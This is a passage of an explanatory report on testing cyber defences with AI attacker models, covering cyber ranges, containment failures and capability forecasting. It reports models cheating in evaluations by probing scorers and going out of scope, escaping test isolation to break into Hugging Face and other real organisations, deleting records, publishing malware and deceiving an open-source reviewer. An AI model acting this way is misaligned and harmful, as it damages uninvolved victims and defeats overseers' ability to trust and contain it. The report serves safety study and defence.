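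The teams also found that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it, and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. If so, defenders can do much of this work without the most dangerous attacker available. But the newer model found far more bugs in Firefox, which suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot. Both findings may be right, because carefully organised searches with ordinary models can find many flaws in code that nobody has examined this way before, and the stronger model may only show its advantage once those are fixed.

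This kind of search is safe because nothing gets attacked, but it covers only the code, so it can't find an employee's reused password or a server that an administrator set up incorrectly. The pilot's organisers plan to extend it to private code, which, unlike public code, hasn't already been reviewed for release. Departments will first have to decide what they can safely share with the companies that run the models.

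### Industrial equipment in a laboratory

Physical systems are harder to copy, because software can only approximate how a pump or a circuit breaker behaves. So Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cyber security services, used real equipment. Its test, which became public in October 2026, used an isolated network in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, to represent a manufacturing plant. The network had hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, sensors and a robotic arm.

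According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, AI models achieved all eight attack objectives Booz Allen had chosen. The testers gave the models the network address ranges to examine but no code or engineering documents. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. As a sensible precaution, the rules required a person to approve any action with a physical effect, but a real attacker would not need to wait for approval.

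Firewalls, separated networks and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. These setbacks for the models are more useful to a plant operator than the score of eight out of eight, because they show which defences delayed the attacker. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal ways of communicating, as a skilled engineer could have done. The results might have been different at a factory that had changed its passwords.

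Booz Allen chose the equipment, the objectives and the definition of success, and it benefits commercially if plant owners are worried. Its test can be roughly compared with a real intrusion. In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible way into industrial equipment, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. In both cases, AI reduced the time and expertise needed but did not invent new kinds of attack. One failed intrusion with an earlier model is not enough to show that the laboratory was unrealistically easy.

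A study by another security company, Frenos, was much broader but involved no actual attacks. Frenos gave ten models information about water and power systems and asked them to choose targets' weak points and plan attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulated runs. The three best commercial models produced plans that Frenos considered workable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

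Frenos says that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that they did not have, and that the study did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. In The Last Ones, a model that assumed access it lacked would get an error message and have to try something else. A written plan isn't tested in this way, so a 90% success rate at planning can't be compared with a 90% success rate on a range. Frenos also withheld the models' names, which makes it hard to check why its gap between commercial and open-weight models looks so much wider than the few months that AISI found.

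### What a copy can and can't preserve

Software is the easiest part of an organisation to copy. A staging copy can have the same programs, permissions and alarms as the original, so a flaw found in one is normally present in the other. But if somebody changes a setting on the working system after the copy was last updated, the test doesn't cover that change.

Simulated networks mostly leave out people. Zero Energy has no real users whom an attacker model could trick into revealing a password, or who might leave one in a spreadsheet, so in that respect it is harder to attack than a real company. It is also easier in another respect, because no employee will notice something odd and phone a colleague. In a real emergency, staff may pull out cables, switch to paper or shut down a service even though no written plan tells them to. Such improvisation may stop an attacker who has beaten the software,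 but tests on a simulated network can't show how often.

Outside suppliers and services are also hard to include in a test. Most organisations now depend on cloud companies to check logins and run their security tools, but Zero Energy includes no such services. AISI acknowledges that a network housed entirely on its owner's premises is unusual today. Adding cloud services would make a test more realistic, but testers have no right to attack the cloud company's systems, and connecting to them would give the attacker model a way to reach the outside world. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and separately monitored what the models did. AISI had good reason to be careful, because AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in a July 2026 test with internet access, described in AISI's *Incident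 Report*.

Size is also a problem. Zero Energy is small and lacks the forgotten machines that accumulate in a large company over the years. A bigger network takes longer to explore but probably also has more neglected systems to break into. Neither of AISI's corporate ranges reproduces an attack on hundreds of organisations at once.

Some of these omissions make a range easier to attack than a real organisation and others make it harder, so researchers can't correct a range result by simply adjusting it up or down. Success on a range is good evidence that the attacker can do the technical work, but failure is weaker evidence that a real organisation would be safe, because real organisations have ways in that the range's designers didn't include.

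### When the attacker breaks the rules of the test

All this depends on the model attacking the target it was given, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, shows that models often do not. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or breaks the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software for the answer.

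Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its runs without being asked to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of 14.1% for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats its counts as minimums because it used another AI model to look for the attempts, and that model may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which AISI thinks is because training details matter more than general ability.

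Successful cheating usually makes a defence look worse than it is. If the model gets the answer from the test software, the testers record a break-in that never happened. But a failed attempt to cheat can make the defence look better than it is, because the model has used part of its budget on something other than the target. Some shortcuts are also real weaknesses. Real attackers ignore a test's rules, so if a model gets in by a forbidden route that also exists in the working system, the owner should want to know. Testers have to decide case by case whether a shortcut belongs to the target or only to the test.

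A model that searches for the scoring software is also behaving as if it knows it is in a test. If it would act differently against a real target, its score could be wrong even when it follows every rule. It might hold back, as Kaur warns, or take risks it would avoid if it had something to lose. Questioning the model and reading its reasoning are both unreliable checks. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. There is little reason to expect a model's account of itself to be more reliable on whether it tried its hardest.

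AISI's staff therefore review the records of its published capability tests by hand, and as far as they know, no reported result came from undetected cheating. This review takes time and will get harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, far more than anyone could read closely, even if much of it was repetition. Testers can have other models read the records first, but AISI warns that this may also become less effective as the models under test improve. At worst, cheating can invalidate a test. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

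## What harm have AI attackers done while under test?

During tests in 2026, attacker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations. A model that cheats inside a sealed network can at worst spoil the test, but one with internet access may break into other people's computers to cheat.

The models had internet access for different reasons. OpenAI had isolated its test, but the isolation failed. At the testing contractor Irregular, a configuration mistake left open a connection that the developers thought was closed. AISI gave its models internet access on purpose.

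### OpenAI's isolation fails

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had reduced the models' refusals and removed the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, so that it could measure the full extent of the models' abilities. The test computers had no direct internet access.

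The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its working servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models could also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data.

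METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, studied the records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was pointless because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

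OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the company found that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. It made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

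Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, used open-source models to reconstruct it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its models had carried out the attack.

### An open connection at Irregular

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the usual misuse filters and monitoring, for the same reason as at OpenAI, but kept their safety training. Anthropic's instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access.

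Three Claude models broke into three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model got into another company's systems but stopped when it identified them as real.

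Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 old test runs, and found these cases. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which came to light in August while Anthropic was collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

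In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is reasonable, since it took another company's accident to prompt the search.

Other developers had the same problem at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. IBM, citing a Reuters report, writes that Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Google has since disclosed another case involving Irregular.

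Adding up these disclosures would not give a reliable number of victims. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real website, so they may be describing the same one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the public cases to a single test scenario and calls them "not materially separate incidents". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the postmortem gives no total and uses words such as "several" and "a handful". Irregular had earlier declined to tell The Record whether the problem had affected other clients.

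### AISI opens the internet on purpose

In late July, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It too switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

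Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). AISI reported none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start, because one agent left behind accounts and material that later agents found and used.

### How long the attacks went unnoticed

| Test | Attack began | Tester noticed | Delay | How the tester noticed |
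|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | General security alert about data leaving a test system |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | Alert about unusual activity on an internal system |
| Anthropic at Irregular, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months | Search of old test records |
| Anthropic at Irregular, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting records for an outside review |

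AISI shut down its test within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. That is several times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra later needed to get through AISI's hardened range.

None of the alerts in the table came from a monitor built to watch the test. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using records from this incident.

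### Was it the models' behaviour or the testers' security?

Some specialists blame the testers. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Security analysts at IANS likewise emphasise missed warnings and weak governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

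Anthropic leaned toward the same view in July, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). Its models had orders to attack something, and Anthropic had wrongly told them that they couldn't reach the internet.

In its September reassessment, Anthropic withdrew this view, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the attack and changed the evidence available to it. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of the original evidence by itself were also much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system.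 Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The research model that stopped by itself was also rerun, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring. Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would act on the real internet.

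Only two of the seven models AISI tested took unsanctioned actions, which suggests that the model also matters. The other five may have been better behaved or just less capable. AISI also wrote some tasks badly, which led agents in a number of runs to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Both explanations can be true, because a sealed network would have stopped Mythos 5 whatever its reasoning, and a more cautious model would not have used the open connection. The charge of neglecting basic controls fits Irregular better than OpenAI, whose models escaped a tested environment through previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. People planning a test should probably put security first, because they can check a network before the run more easily than they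 can check a model's restraint. Anthropic's pre-release checks, for example, had not revealed how far its models would go.

### What containment takes away from a test

AISI and OpenAI both gave the models some access because a real attacker can look things up and download new tools. Without these options, a model may fail at something it could do outside the test, which would make the defence look stronger than it is. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. OpenAI had allowed less access, giving agents a controlled way to install software.

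Realism can also make it hard for a model to tell when it has left a test. Designers fill cyber ranges with lifelike companies and documents, so a target that looks real may still be part of the range. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a partial remedy that takes little effort, which is to tell the model which targets and actions are allowed and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

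Testers also need some tasks that an attacker can't complete, so that they can find the limit of its ability, but such tasks seem to encourage models to go beyond what the test allows. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

Anthropic therefore wants testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution. This is easy on a range with planted weaknesses, but the owner of a real defence runs a test to find out whether there is a way in. If the defence is good, the attacker model's task is impossible. The tests from which defenders would learn the most may thus be the most likely to lead a model to act outside the test's limits.

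### What testers changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed both its internal tests and those run by outside partners, under stricter rules. Tests now have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. Testers should first have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. During the test, a monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that crosses them and alert a person.

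AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also building live monitoring and finer network controls, which it hopes will preserve some of the realism. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to Semafor's source. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and locked away the research model. It now monitors the reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in tests and training that involve tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

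These measures slow down research and testing. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure, and Anthropic's outside testers lost several weeks of work on unreleased models. The measures also weaken some results, because an attack that fails without internet access is weaker evidence that the defence would hold elsewhere.

Live monitoring interferes less with realism, but it has to distinguish forbidden hacking from the hacking the testers asked for. Irregular has pointed out that existing tools flag offensive behaviour in general, so they could raise many false alarms. A monitor that stops the run at every alarm may end an attack that was about to expose a real weakness.

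Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation.

OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. If the models still attack their permitted targets equally well in that set-up, testers could keep these protections on without weakening the test much.

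### Why there is no accident rate

The decision rule for running a test depends on the probability of an accident. The incidents show that this probability is above zero, but not how large it is. Anthropic's first search found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Adding the fourth incident and dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1 in 69 million. AISI's figure is 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12.

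None of these figures is a general accident rate for tests with attacker models. Anthropic's wider search covered much material unrelated to hacking, and AISI's figure comes from a single evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access. A useful rate would require the total number of runs across all testers, including runs where nothing went wrong, grouped by how capable the model was and whether it could reach the internet. It would also require the number of incidents, which Irregular hasn't published.

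The runs are not independent. Four of the six found in Anthropic's first search were repeats of one exercise against the same victim, and OpenAI's agents worked together. But the known cases are a minimum, because some victims noticed nothing and Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

The number of disclosures in July and August may reflect how hard people were looking more than how often accidents happen. After the first two came within nine days, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. More soon followed, but several involved the same contractor and the same mistake.

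The damage so far is also a poor guide to how bad an accident could be. The known losses are mostly stolen login details, private code and data, plus the cleanup work. In AISI's worst case, the outcome depended on whether one reviewer would approve malicious code for software that the public uses.

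## Can a weaker stand-in predict a stronger attacker?

Testers could lower the risk of such accidents by using a less capable stand-in, either a human team or a weaker model, in place of the attacker the defence is meant to stop. One failed attack by a stand-in is weak evidence about how a stronger attacker would do, but a series of results may be more informative. If each new model gets further through the defence than the last, testers can try to predict when one will defeat it.

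### Four kinds of stand-in

An older or smaller model is usually the cheapest stand-in. Its results carry over to newer models if they can do everything it can and their extra successes follow a regular pattern. The first condition is only roughly true. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

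A team of human experts is a good stand-in for an AI attacker if the AI would use the same methods as skilled people and the defence doesn't depend on attackers being slow or few. The Firefox bugs meet the first condition, since Mozilla thinks an elite researcher could have found every one, but not the second. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that no human team could have found that many so quickly. Human testers can therefore show that an attack works, but not what happens when someone tries thousands of attacks in a week.

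Testers can also use a model that is skilled in only one part of an attack, such as finding flaws in code. This is safer because the model can't carry out the whole attack. Testers who do this assume they can predict a whole attack by examining each part separately and combining the results. However, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

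In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks that each test one skill, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. The short tasks alone would have made GLM-5.2 look like a better substitute for Opus 4.6 than it was. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

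The last kind of stand-in is a weaker attacker with compensating advantages, such as inside access, more time or knowledge of the defence. Every model that attacks The Last Ones starts inside the network, much as bank testers may receive a "leg-up". The result carries over to a stronger attacker if these advantages help the stand-in at least as much as extra skill would help the stronger attacker. Inside access can replace the initial break-in, but it doesn't get a model past a later step where it is stuck, such as step 11. To learn about the steps after that, testers would have to let the model start again from step 12.

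### How extrapolation works

To extrapolate, testers run several attackers of different strengths against the same target and record how well each does. They fit a line or curve to the results, then extend it to an attacker they haven't run. The attacking model's release date and the computing budget for each attempt are two measures of strength that are easy to obtain.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on AISI's short tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, as does progress on The Last Ones. As a formula, success = *a* + *b* × log₂(budget), where *b* is the gain in percentage points from each doubling of the budget. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4. Two more doublings, to 200 million tokens,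 would raise success to about 41%. The gains must eventually shrink, because success can't exceed 100%.

A trend line fitted to runs with small token budgets can also be too low or too flat. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. According to AISI, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest attacks first. No model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would not have seen even the best model complete the attack.

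Long runs are affordable for a single target. At 50 million tokens, the average run in AISI's study cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are repeated many times. AISI is working on ways to estimate the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

### The Last Ones before and after April 2026

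No model finished The Last Ones before April 2026, so counting only complete attacks would have shown no progress on the range between August 2024 and February 2026. But models were completing more steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, averaged 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8.

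A simple model shows why the two measures behave differently. Suppose an attacker has the same chance *q* of getting past each step, and the run ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then *q*^32, and the average number of steps completed is *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^32. Working backwards from the reported averages gives the following figures.

| Attacker and budget | Average steps completed | Implied chance per step | Implied chance of finishing | Complete attacks |
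|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 63% | Less than 1 in a million | None |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | None |
| Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | 16 | 95% | 22% | None |
| Mythos Preview (April), 100 million tokens | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Between the first two rows, the average rises almost sixfold, while the chance of finishing goes from practically zero to 5%. Ten runs with a 5% chance each will produce no complete attack about 59% of the time. The count of complete attacks therefore stays at zero through most of the improvement, then climbs quickly as the chance per step gets close to 100%. The average starts rising much earlier because failed runs also add to it.

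The simple model is too pessimistic about the defence. It implies about two complete attacks in ten for Opus 4.6 at the larger budget, when there were none. This is probably because it treats all steps as equally hard. In the best run before April, an AI model completed 22 of the 32 steps, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* equates to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need. The remaining ten steps would then take 8 hours, or 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each of the 22. A model that has completed two-thirds of the steps may therefore have done less than half of the work. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

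In AISI's test, the April version of Mythos Preview matched the best previous single run on average, and the later version raised the number of complete attacks from three to six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later figures.

These counts are too small to rank the attackers. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes in 20 runs would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on other simulated networks, also found that results varied a lot from run to run. It found that the systems struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in.

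Partial progress showed that a complete attack was getting closer, but not when it would happen. With a budget of 10 million tokens, models had gained about one step every two months since August 2024. With 100 million, the average rose by six steps in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Because the budgets differ, comparing these rates isn't a fair measure of acceleration, but anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a complete attack to take longer.

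### Can a bigger budget imitate a newer model?

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when its budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed another six beyond that with the same 100 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 had kept improving at the same rate, it would have needed about a billion tokens per run to match the April version of Mythos Preview on average. AISI puts the cost of 100 million tokens at $85, so such a run would cost roughly $850. That is a modest price for estimating the next model's performance in advance, and it wouldn't require building anything new.

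This substitution works only if the older model keeps improving as it uses more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that three of the five models it examined on The Last Ones, including Opus 4.6, were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it lacked the skill to go further, so more tokens would only have produced more failed attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but near the top of the range.

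The same paper compared generations of models, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On short cyber tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach, and the gains were larger on harder tasks. An older model can make fuller use of its existing skills in a longer run, but it won't necessarily gain the skills needed for the hardest tasks.

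### Estimates of how fast attackers improve

Researchers also measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI defines the length of each task in its collection of short cyber exercises as the time an expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

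If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The forecast is very sensitive to *d*. AISI estimated *d* at 8 months in November 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

Independent researchers have also reached different figures. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates a doubling time of about 5 months from five public sets of tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals to measure how long the study's tasks take people.

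| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI's revision alone doubles the capability a defender should expect a year later. The token budget matters even more. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If capability doubles every 4.7 months on the slower trend, it doubles about every 2.9 months on the steeper one and grows about 17-fold in a year.

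Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, which shows that a trend can fit past models well and still fail to predict the next ones. AISI's February estimate hadn't depended on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

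Part of the difficulty was that the test's tasks were too easy for the models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. When a model passes nearly everything, its horizon could be anywhere above the longest tasks, so defenders know that the attacker has improved but not by how much.

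A time horizon also measures only the attacker's ability, not the strength of any particular defence. Even with a perfect forecast that models will manage 24-hour tasks by next summer, a hospital wouldn't know whether its alarms would catch such a model. To find out, it would have to run successive models against a staging copy of its own systems and record how far each gets, as AISI does on its ranges.

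### Attacks that a trend doesn't show

Extrapolation works best when a stronger attacker does more of what weaker ones already do. In early 2026, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and the exploits worked only in the test environment. Anthropic concluded that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The conclusion was right about Opus 4.6, but newer Claude models soon made it outdated.

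In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the new model and got 181 working exploits. The two earlier successes were comparable to partial progress on The Last Ones, and Anthropic called them concerning at the time. Each cost about $2,000, so an attacker with money could already have bought the capability, though only in a crude form.

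Another of Carlini and colleagues' tests graded partial progress but gave less warning. They ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched programs. Nobody could have extrapolated to the fifth level from two models of the same generation with one third-level result each.

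An attack may also need to combine several mistakes in the code. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It consisted of two mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in code that normal use could never reach. Together they let an outsider crash the machine. A tester who checked the mistakes one at a time could reasonably have dismissed both.

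An attacker's progress can look sudden when an attack combines several flaws. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and correctly using each flaw, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of success is 1% for an attack that needs two flaws and 0.01% for one that needs four. If the chance per flaw rises fivefold, to 50%, the chance of success rises 25-fold for the two-flaw attack, to 25%, and 625-fold for the four-flaw attack, to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but Mythos Preview did write a browser exploit that combined four flaws.

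Defenders also can't check every combination of flaws, because 100 apparently harmless flaws form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. They can still use what weak testers find, because an attack that needs several flaws fails if any one of them is fixed. Fixing either of the OpenBSD mistakes would probably have prevented the crash. Small repairs may therefore be more useful than they seem, although no team has time to fix every oddity in its code.

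Attackers can combine their work too. RAND, an American research organisation, saw one model build on another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that this could make partly repaired systems faster and cheaper to exploit. Testers who give each stand-in a fresh copy of the target won't see this. They could instead leave one stand-in's changes in place for the next, which would make the two harder to compare but bring the test closer to what a real network may face.

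### What testers can conclude from a stand-in

If a stand-in breaks in through a real flaw in the defences, rather than a fault in the test, the owner should assume that stronger attackers can use that flaw too, though an occasional newer model might miss it. When AISI used models to attack a copy of its own research platform, every model it tried found something worth fixing, and AISI thinks almost any recent model would be useful for such tests.

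When each new stand-in gets further through an attack than the last, defenders have good reason to begin repairs before any of them completes it. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones in February 2026, and a new model finished it in April. An organisation that takes most of a year to test and repair its systems can't wait for the first complete attack to begin.

The point where a stand-in gets stuck is also useful to know. It may be a strong defence that the owner should protect and copy elsewhere, or a quirk of the test. Testers can find out by restarting the attacker beyond that point. If it then reaches the end without getting stuck again, that obstacle was the only thing stopping it.

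Testers cannot soundly infer from stand-ins' failures that a defence will last until a given date. Fitting a trend makes such a forecast more disciplined, but it assumes that the next attacker will follow the trend, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not. The forecast is also least reliable when the stand-ins are weakest, because if they all fail at the second step, testers have almost nothing to extrapolate from. Testers learn more from a stand-in that gets most of the way through, but running it will be nearly as dangerous as running the attacker they were trying to avoid.

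## How can biological defences be tested without making anything dangerous?

Accidents are much harder to accept in biology than in computing. If an attacker model damages a server, the owner can restore it from a backup, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading between people. It copies itself and mutates, and the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which must be developed, manufactured and injected one person at a time. Testers also have no replica of a human population on which to try an attack safely.

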